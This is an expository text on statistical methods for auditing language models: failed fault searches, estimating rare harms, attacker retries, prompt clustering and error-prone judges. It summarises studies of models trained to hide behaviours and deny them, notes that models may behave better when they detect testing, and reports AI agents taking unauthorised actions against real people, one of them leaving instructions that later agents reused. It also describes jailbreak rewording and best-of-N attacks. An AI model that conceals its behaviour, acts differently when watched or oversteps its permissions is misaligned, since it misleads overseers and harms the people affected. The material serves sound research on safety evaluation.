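If a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models (q₁) and 10% of safe ones (q₀), a single failed search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Plain sampling would need about 4,400 harmless replies to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models produce harm in 1 in 1,000 replies and safe models in 1 in 2,000. A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a search informative. If q₁ is still 90% but q₀ is 85%, five failed searches divide the odds by only 7.6, and if the two rates are equal, a failed search doesn't change the odds.

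A whole search counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply. A second trial must start again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. To measure q₁, the auditor needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their searches succeed on them.

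For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them to avoid admitting it. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which has a second model write varied texts for the target to continue.

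Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that a model has a fault of this kind, and the search never raises a false alarm on a clean model. One failed run with chat access lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 39%, and one with the best tool lowers it to 30%, so neither comes close to clearing the model.

Repeating the search may not help much, because some faults are far harder to find than others. With chat access, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17. Results also depended on the training method. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on demonstrations and then trained more strongly against confessing.

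If half of all faults each turned up in 71% of runs and the other half never did, the average would be the same 35.5%, but ten runs that found nothing would only halve the odds that a fault exists. If every fault had a 35.5% chance of turning up in each run, those ten runs would divide the odds by 80. An auditor who plans to repeat a search therefore needs its success rate for each kind of fault, not just the average.

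A failed search in a real audit would be weaker evidence than these figures suggest, for two reasons. Kaur points out that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, in which case the success rate on the positive control would overstate the rate on the real target. Also, all 56 models in AuditBench have a fault, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that has none. The investigator makes ten guesses every time, and in a real audit nobody knows in advance whether any of them is right.

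## Estimating harms too rare for plain sampling

To measure how often a harm occurs, an auditor can sample ordinary replies and count the harmful ones. If the harm occurs once in a million replies, very few auditors can sample enough replies to do this. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such rates from far fewer replies. Most of them require more access to the model than an outside auditor has, and the rest rely on an assumption about harms that the auditor hasn't seen.

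### What counting costs

Dividing the standard error of the observed harm rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), by p gives the relative error, which for small p is approximately

1/√(np).

Precision depends on np, the expected number of harmful replies in the sample. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 harmful replies. To find that many, the auditor has to draw about 100,000 replies if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 100 million if it is 1 in a million. Certifying that the rate is below 1 in a million takes fewer replies, but by the rule of three the auditor still needs about three million, all of them harmless.

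One harmful reply in a million is a noticeable rate for a popular chatbot. A chatbot that answers a million queries a day would give one harmful reply a day on average. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At the same rate, that would mean about 2,500 harmful replies a day. One hour of that traffic contains the 100 million replies that the auditor needs. The developer could measure the rate after release if it had a judge that could label that many replies, but the harmful ones would already have reached users.

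### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a standard technique for estimating rare events. The auditor draws replies from an altered version of the model that errs more often, then corrects for the alteration. Write P(y) for the probability that the original model gives reply y to a certain prompt, Q(y) for the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(y) for the judge's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The original model's harm rate on that prompt is

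Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y), adding up all possible replies y.

The right-hand side is an average over replies from the altered model. The auditor can therefore draw n replies from that model and estimate the harm rate as

(1/n) × the sum of P(y)/Q(y) over the harmful replies drawn.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in a million times, and the alteration makes every harmful reply 100,000 times as probable, so the altered model gives one once in ten times. In 1,000 replies from the altered model, the auditor expects 100 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a harmful reply, so they add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of one in a million. The relative error is about 9.5%, and matching it with replies from the original model would take more than 100 million of them.

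Real alterations change the probabilities of different harmful replies by different factors. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that make it up, so small differences compound. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less probable in the original model than in the altered one, the ratio for the whole reply is about 1 in 28,500. When the ratios vary this much, a few replies can dominate the sum and the relative error grows. The ideal altered model would give only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original gives them. Every ratio would then equal the harm rate, so a single reply would be enough to estimate it. Building that model would require already knowing the harm rate, but auditors can try to approximate it.

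Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make their altered model by shifting the original's internal activations so that it refuses less often. To keep it close to the original, they can mix in the original's probabilities at every token, or switch back to the original after the opening tokens. After a switch, both models give each further token the same probability, so the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response depends only on the opening. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings that come closest to the ideal.

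### Ten thousand replies to the same prompt

Before testing the estimator, Angell and colleagues counted harmful replies directly. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT collection, without any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. For each request, they first generated one "greedy" reply, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and then 10,000 random replies.

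| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy reply | Prompts with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts every prompt with at least one of its 10,000 replies flagged as harmful, so 74.0% is a share of prompts, not the rate of harmful replies. Judge errors could also inflate this figure, since a judge that wrongly flagged an average of one harmless reply in 10,000 would put 63% of prompts in that column even if every reply were harmless. Such errors probably don't explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same judge flagged far fewer prompts for Olmo-3-7B.

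Importance sampling estimates from 500 to 1,000 replies per prompt by the altered model generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies, which is 10 to 20 times as many. The method also needed fewer replies than plain sampling in tests of flattery and invented facts, and the reduction was largest where these were rare.

The comparison is weakest at the lowest rates, where an auditor needs the method most. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, counting the harmful replies in a sample of 10,000 gives a relative error of about 100%, so agreement with the count is weak evidence for the method. Angell and colleagues also left out every prompt with a count of zero. By the figures in the table, these were about a quarter of the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B. Some of the prompts they kept will have had counts that were too high by chance. For example, a prompt with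 a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000, which would make the measured rate at least ten times too high. One of the estimates for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the estimates are useful, because they identified wordings that were more likely to produce harmful replies. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword each request in 25 ordinary ways and estimated the harm rate for every version. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised the estimate from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. For each of 100 requests, they then drew 100 new ordinary replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wording to 61%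 with the rewording, and the other two models tested showed similar rises.

These are all rates for single prompts. As with Miller's repeated questions, measuring each prompt more precisely doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 always leads to harm and the others never do, an auditor who learns the exact rate for 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of finding that every rate is zero.

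### A precise estimate that is too low

Importance sampling also introduces a new kind of false negative, because it misses any harm the altered model never produces. Suppose the original model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million replies and helps with fraud nine times in a million. The altered model gives the medical advice once in ten replies but never helps with fraud. With 1,000 replies from the altered model, the auditor will estimate a harm rate of one in a million, with a relative error of about 9.5%, when the true rate is ten in a million. More replies will only narrow the error range around this wrong estimate. If the highest acceptable rate is five in a million, the auditor will wrongly certify the model.

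The formula rules this case out by requiring that the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. Angell and colleagues meet this requirement by mixing in the original model or switching back to it. But even a tiny probability of producing each harmful reply satisfies the formula, and that is of little help in a real audit. If the altered model helps with fraud once in 100,000 replies, 99% of audits with 1,000 replies will contain no fraud and give an estimate of about one in a million. In the other 1%, a single fraudulent reply counts as 0.9 of a harmful reply and raises the estimate to about 900 in a million. Statisticians call the estimate unbiased because its average over all possible audits is correct, but nearly every audit gives about a tenth of the true rate.

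As a safeguard, the auditor could draw half of the replies from the unaltered model. To rule out an unforeseen harm at a rate of one in a million, the auditor would then need about six million replies, twice as many as with plain sampling. Using the altered model saves replies only for the kinds of harm it readily produces.

Liu and colleagues measured the error that comes from reusing samples after the definition of harm changes, using a model that writes children's stories. They estimated how often a story's toxicity score would reach 5 with two methods that aim their samples at harmful text, one of them from Angell and colleagues. Both estimates were within 8% of a reference count. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 3, as a regulator might widen a definition of harm, and reused the same samples. The estimates were then 58% and 61% too low, because the methods had favored the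 most toxic stories and mostly missed the milder ones. An auditor whose client changes the definition of harm should therefore draw new samples.

Shifting a model's activations requires its weights, the numbers set in training, and computing the ratios requires the probability that each version of the model gives to every token. An auditor with black-box access has neither. The developer has both and could run the calculation for the auditor, but would then choose the altered model, and a poor choice tends to give a reassuring result. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. For a reasoning model, the ratio would also cover every token of the reasoning, so small differences would compound over more tokens.

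### Copying the promising replies

Liu and colleagues take all their text from the original model, so they don't need the altered one. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, comes from physics simulations. Suppose the auditor starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses them after a few tokens. Ten look as if they might become harmful and 990 don't. The auditor draws 500 replies from each group, copying the suspicious ones many times and dropping some of the others. Each group keeps its total weight, so a suspicious reply now has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002 and any other reply 0.99/500 = 0.00198. The model then continues all 1,000, and the auditor can repeat these steps at later pauses.

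If five of the promising replies are harmful and none of the others are, the estimated harm rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a plain sample of 1,000 replies would include a harmful one in only about 10% of audits. If the auditor sorts the replies badly, the estimate becomes less precise but stays correct on average. A harm that nobody foresaw can still turn up among the unpromising replies, where each harmful reply adds about twice as much to the estimate as it would in plain sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, their three best versions were within about 2% of the new reference count.

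The savings so far are modest. In the main test on the story model, with a harm rate of about 12 in a million, the best version needed a little under half as many replies as plain sampling for the same precision. Its estimates, each from a run of 14,336 replies, still had a standard deviation of 20 in a million, more than the rate itself. By the same calculation, the method of Angell and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many replies as plain sampling on this prompt. The best versions sorted unfinished replies by the model's internal activations, at least early on. An auditor who can have the model continue a partial reply but can't see its activations could use only the version that relies on the toxicity score alone, which did worse than plain sampling.

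Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 replies each. The last column below comes from the formula for counting, with the same 5,120 replies:

| Kind of request | Harm rate | Error of weighted ensemble | Error of importance sampling | Standard error of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 14% | 31% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 16% | 44% | 7% |
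| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 26% | 129% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble had a lower error relative to the harm rate than importance sampling in every comparison, but these harms are common enough for the auditor to count them in a plain sample.

### Scoring an estimator that returns zero

An estimator of rare harms often finds nothing and returns zero, and some ways of scoring estimators can't handle that. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of zero is infinitely far from the truth. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate e, the penalty is

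∫ (t − p)/(t + d)ᶜ dt, taken from t = p to t = e.

The small number d keeps the penalty finite when e is zero, and c sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With c = 2 and d at 1% of the true probability, the penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.0 for one ten times too low, and 95 for an estimate of zero. With c near 1.5, the penalties for being ten times too high and ten times too low are about the same. Deliberately shifting estimates up or down can't improve the expected score, because the penalty is smallest when the estimate equals the true probability.

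Parulekar and Liu used the score to compare ways of estimating how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice. Their own method breaks the rare event into steps. If each step has a probability of about 1 in 10, six steps together have a probability of about one in a million. At each step, the method keeps the cases closest to the target, copies them, varies the copies slightly and raises the threshold. It varies the model's internal activations instead of text, so it relies on a fitted description of typical activations, and a poor fit biases the estimate. An older method splits each activation into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, turning n real cases into n² artificial ones. It tends to overestimate the probability.

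The stepwise method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor may reasonably prefer it for that reason. Both methods need access to the model's internals. The tests covered only single tokens in models with one to four layers, so nobody has yet shown that either method can estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful replies.

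### Lower bounds that need no confidence level

Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the harm rate instead of estimating it. For a given prompt, the possible replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives each branch a known probability. A search program follows the branches most likely to lead to harm and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This sum can't exceed the true harm rate, which is the total probability of all harmful replies. Unlike a 95% confidence bound, it has no 5% chance of being wrong, and a poor search only makes it smaller.

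In one experiment, the researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply, and the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from zero to 4.9%. The search proved a harm rate of at least 6 in 10 million for that prompt. Across four experiments, the highest of these lower bounds was 1.3 in a million, and the lowest were zero or too small to matter. These results prove that the model can produce the text, but none comes near a limit of 1 in 100. In three of the experiments, any reply containing one of three listed terms also counted as harmful, even if it was harmless.

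A low bound is no evidence of safety, since the search may have missed the harmful branches. To prove safety in the same way, an auditor would have to find harmless replies that together make up almost all of the probability. This might work for a prompt that nearly always gets the same short refusal, but when replies are long and varied, there are far too many to add up.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a deployment

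A small audit can also miss a harm because the worst prompts are rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. They first measure, for each prompt in a small sample, the probability p that a reply shows the behaviour. They convert this to a score,

s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then assume that, among the worst prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts with a score above s falls along a straight line. This holds if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three families that the largest values in big samples tend to follow. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

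A straight line in s means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts and gets the first two rows of this table:

| Share of prompts at least this bad | Harm probability per reply | −ln p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | Measured |
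| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 6.1 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 4.1 | Forecast |

The factor is two-thirds, so the auditor should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce harm in about one in 60 replies, compared with one in 10,000 for the worst prompt in the sample.

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the prompts gave an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The Gumbel forecasts were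 too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, which makes them safer for a regulator worried about missing a danger.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute but much smaller than the probability that the model gives some harmful answer. In a smaller experiment closer to a real audit, the researchers drew 100 to 500 replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of replies. An auditor with black-box access could do the same but would need to sample many replies per prompt.

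The forecast assumes that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues support this with an analogy to how models improve with training, and with forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Nobody can check the trend at rates too low to measure, which is also true of Butler and Finelli's extrapolated failure rates for flight software. A harm that needs a trigger found in one prompt in a million will almost certainly not affect the ten highest scores in a sample of 1,000. The forecast also assumes that prompts in use come from the same population as those in the audit, and that assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model.

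### When an attacker tries a thousand times

An attacker doesn't have to accept the first refusal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what share of harmful requests will succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, it follows that

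share of requests that still fail after N attempts ≈ C × N^(−r),

where r is small if many requests have a chance of success close to zero. In one of their simulated settings, r is 0.4 and the average chance of success is 9.1% per attempt. About 26% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and about 11% after 1,000. If every request had the same 9.1% chance, fewer than 1 in 10,000 would survive even 100 attempts. An auditor who knows only the average success rate therefore can't tell what a persistent attacker will achieve.

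Feng and colleagues estimate r from n attempts per request, then multiply the share of requests still failing after n attempts by (n/N)^r to predict the share still failing after N. They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three automated attack methods, two models and two judges, using 100 attempts per request to forecast the share that would succeed within 1,000. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that will always fail.

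Testing each attack with only one attempt can also rank the attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalization did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

This method needs only replies and labels, so it suits an auditor with black-box access. It is weakest at estimating the share of requests with a chance of success near zero, which 100 attempts can barely measure. If some requests can never succeed, the true curve levels off while the formula keeps rising towards 100%, making the forecast too high. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, however, forecasts were slightly too low in nine of the 12 combinations. These tests covered only a tenfold extrapolation, and an attacker with a million attempts would be far outside that range. The choice of judge mattered more than the forecasting error. For the letter-changing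 attack on Llama-3.1-8B, 97.6% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other, a larger gap than the error of any of the 12 forecasts.

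## Errors that more samples do not remove

The error rates calculated so far depend on four assumptions: trials are independent, the judge labels every reply correctly, the audited prompts resemble real ones, and the model behaves in the audit as it does in use. If trials are not independent, the auditor has less information than the same number of independent replies would provide. If any of the other assumptions is false, the auditor measures the wrong rate, and a larger sample only makes that measurement more precise.

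### Families of similar prompts

Kaur notes that benchmark authors usually build their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so the second reply tells the auditor less than the first. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if replies to the same family of prompts are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always get the same label. With m replies per family, the variance of the observed harm rate is larger than with independent replies by a factor called the design effect:

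1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect. Suppose an auditor collects 2,500 replies from 100 families of 25 prompts, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the audit is about as informative as 735 independent replies. Writing more variants of the same requests hardly helps. Collecting 10,000 replies from the same 100 families would raise the effective sample size only to 917, and no number of variants could raise it above 100/0.1 = 1,000.

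Clustering raises both error rates. Suppose the chatbot's auditor reports a breach at four or more harmful replies in 1,000, but the replies come from 40 families of 25. If the families' harm rates follow a Beta distribution with ρ = 0.1, the false-positive rate rises from 1.9% to 8.8% and the false-negative rate from 1.0% to 10.8%. The auditor may happen to pick one bad family and fail an acceptable model, or miss the bad families and pass an unacceptable one.

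Clustering also makes clean results less convincing. An unacceptable model gives 300 harmless replies in a row 4.9% of the time if the replies are independent, but 23% of the time if they come from 12 families of 25 replies each. The auditor needs 25 families, or 625 replies, to bring that chance below 5%. Multiplying the usual 299 replies by the design effect would give about 1,017, so the effective sample size is only a rough guide when harm is rare. Kaur advises against putting it into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Auditors should instead report the exact bound for the actual counts and a second bound from a model of the clustering.

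Miller estimates the effect of clustering from the data. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score, the clustered standard error is

√(SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs in the same family),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and each pair counts twice. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so DROP carried about as much information as 1,030 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered error was only 10% larger, so auditors can't carry a correction over from one test to another.

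Like the ordinary standard error, the clustered standard error is zero if every reply in a safety audit is harmless, however strong the clustering. The auditor then has to take the within-cluster correlation ρ from earlier audits or assume a cautious upper value.

### More prompts or more replies per prompt?

Several replies to one prompt also form a family. Suppose an auditor draws N prompts and collects K replies to each. Let V be the variance of the harm probability from prompt to prompt, and W the average variance of a single reply's label for a given prompt. The estimated harm rate then has variance

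(V + W/K)/N,

and ρ is V/(V + W). The two models with equal harm rates from the start of the audit example are the extremes. If a model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, V and ρ are zero, and ten replies to one prompt are as good as ten prompts. If it always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, W is zero and repeats add nothing.

Miller works through a case between the two, in which prompts' failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With the number of prompts fixed, two replies per prompt cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the total number of replies, NK, is fixed instead, the variance is smallest when K is 1, so an auditor who can draw new prompts for free should never repeat one to estimate the average harm rate. Repeats make sense if new prompts are expensive. If each costs as much as c replies, the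 best K is √(cW/V), which is 15 when ρ is 0.1 and c is 25.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) makes a stronger case for repeating prompts. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict based on multiple replies 92.5% of the time, with agreement falling from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones.

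That advice suits an auditor who wants to know how the model usually responds to each request, for example to decide which failures to fix. A single reply per prompt can still give an accurate harm rate over many prompts, because some unstable prompts will happen to get a harmful reply and others a harmless one, and these differences average out. The judge also caused some of the label changes. Larsen compared two judges on two of the models, and they agreed on 89.1% of labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, labels changed on 32% of requests with one judge and 27% with the other.

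An auditor can use a pilot to estimate how many replies per prompt are needed to compare individual prompts reliably. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets this number at four times W/V, where W is the variance among replies to the same prompt and V is the variance between prompts, so that differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in their average scores. In an audit of brand recommendations with 250 different questions, one or two replies per question were enough. Żatuchin withdrew an earlier table of fixed recommendations because its numbers were based on synthetic data.

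Whether repeats help also depends on which prompts the conclusion covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the model's average score on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its average score on the larger population of similar questions. Repeated replies alone can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as desired, but not the estimate of generalized accuracy. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

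Keller and colleagues recommend stating which quantity an evaluation measures, and demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model on results from 22 language models. The method estimates how difficult each question is and how consistently each model answers, which often gives narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions than a simple average, though evaluators can check some of them. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 replies, a typical audit would contain too few failures to check many of these assumptions. Drawing more families of prompts is a simpler precaution.

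### Nineteen actions in ten runs

An audit report has to state the unit it counts, because the same events can give very different rates. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models with access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, the AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

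At least one action occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. Dividing the total of 19 actions by 122 gives 16%, but this is not the probability that a run contains an action, because one run can contain several. The share of runs with at least one action was 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). If the runs were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.02 for that difference.

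The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. The incident proves that these models can act this way, but to measure how often they do, an auditor would have to start again with runs isolated from each other.

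### A judge that makes mistakes

Suppose the chatbot's judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The share of replies that it flags is

q = 0.9p + 0.005(1 − p).

If the true harm rate is 0.1%, the judge flags about 0.59% of replies. Because nearly all replies are harmless, even a low false positive rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones. In 1,000 replies, the judge flags about six, of which five are harmless.

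The next table shows the effect on audits of 1,000 replies. It also includes a second judge that never flags a harmless reply but misses half of the harmful ones. The false positives are for a model that gives a harmful reply 1 time in 1,000, and the false negatives are for one that does so 1 time in 100.

| Judge | False positives, breach if k ≥ 4 | False negatives, breach if k ≥ 4 | False positives, pass if k ≤ 4 | False negatives, pass if k ≤ 4 |
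|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 84% | 0.05% | 70% | 0.2% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags none | 0.2% | 26% | 0.02% | 44% |

With the first judge, an auditor who presumes compliance will report a breach by an acceptable model 84% of the time. This error becomes almost certain with 10,000 replies, because the judge flags about 59 replies from the acceptable model and the cut-off is 16. The second judge makes an unacceptable model appear to have a harm rate of 0.5%. This matters most if the auditor presumes non-compliance, because the model then passes 44% of the time with 1,000 replies and almost always with 10,000.

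A judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal either problem, because both judges label more than 99% of the unacceptable model's replies correctly. The auditor needs two figures: the share of harmful replies the judge catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags.

### Correcting the judge's count

If the auditor knows both figures, solving the equation above gives the true harm rate:

p = (q − F)/(T − F),

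where T is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and F the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978.

Even when the judge's error rates are known exactly, correcting for them leaves the audit less accurate for the same number of replies. The judge now flags 0.59% of the acceptable model's replies and 1.40% of the unacceptable model's, a much smaller ratio than one to ten. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, the auditor has to raise the cut-off for 1,000 replies from 4 to 11, which raises the false-negative rate from 1.0% to 18%. Returning it to 1% would take roughly two and a half times as many replies.

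In practice, the auditor has to estimate T and F from replies that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected harm rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + p² T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies in the human-labelled sample. More machine-labelled replies shrink only the first term. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the human labels between the two kinds of reply, using a small pilot. For a rare harm, p² is tiny, so most of the labels should go to harmless replies.

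*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inputs to certify a model. Its null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above a limit. The method calculates the share of outputs the judge would flag at that limit, then lowers this cut-off to allow for uncertainty in both the human-labelled and machine-labelled samples. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, false certifications stayed at about 5%. With an accurate judge, the test also certified more good models than a test using only the 100 human labels.

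A limit of 1 in 100 is much harder. Feng, Shen and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using, and the chatbot's first judge fails it by a wide margin. Even if the auditor gathers harmful examples separately, the judge helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 1 harmless reply in 1,200. Otherwise, measuring F takes so many human labels that the auditor would do better to use them to estimate the harm rate directly.

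According to the paper's abstract, the test controls the type I error in finite samples, but the theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. A random sample of 100 replies from the acceptable chatbot has a 90% chance of containing no harmful reply, in which case the auditor can't estimate T. It also has a 60% chance of containing no wrong flag, in which case the formula treats F as exactly zero, with no allowance for uncertainty.

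Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average on the large sample and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on the small one. In experiments by Feng, Shen and colleagues, it usually had more power than their own test, but it also needs enough human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes software for such tests, reports that controlling type I error without losing power is hardest at around 15 test items.

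For a rare harm, having people check every flagged reply is cheaper. In an audit of 1,000 replies, the first judge flags about 6 from the acceptable model and 14 from the unacceptable one. The checkers remove the wrong flags, so the only remaining error is the 10% of harmful replies that the judge misses. If a model passes with at most three confirmed harmful replies, the acceptable model fails 1.3% of the time and the unacceptable one passes 2.1% of the time.

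The auditor still has to show that the judge catches at least 90% of harmful replies. It is enough to test the judge on 29 known harmful replies and require it to catch them all. A judge that catches less than 90% passes this test less than 5% of the time. If the judge catches 90% or more, the unacceptable model passes the audit at most 2.1% of the time, so the chance of false certification is below 5% in both cases. However, even a judge that catches 99% fails this test a quarter of the time. The 29 replies must also resemble the harmful replies that this model writes, which may be subtler than the examples in a red team's files.

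The same problem affects comparisons. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of human labels to correct the judge's scores for two models can bias the comparison. Suppose a new model halves the old one's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, but its writing style raises the judge's false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.9%. If the auditor corrects both models' scores using the old model's false positive rate, the new model's estimated harm rate is 0.94%, which hides nearly all of the improvement. To avoid this bias, the auditor needs separate human labels for each model.

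All of these corrections treat the human labels as accurate. If people disagree about what is harmful, even a correctly calculated result depends on whichever definition the labellers used.

### Prompts unlike real use

Kaur shows that an upper confidence bound on the harm rate for test prompts does not apply to deployment without a further assumption. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply in English but does so for 20% of prompts in other languages. An audit in English will find no harmful replies at any sample size. If 30% of users write in other languages, the harm rate in deployment is 6%.

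The auditor can connect the two populations by limiting how much they differ. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in real use as in the test, and a share u of real prompts belongs to kinds that the test leaves out, then

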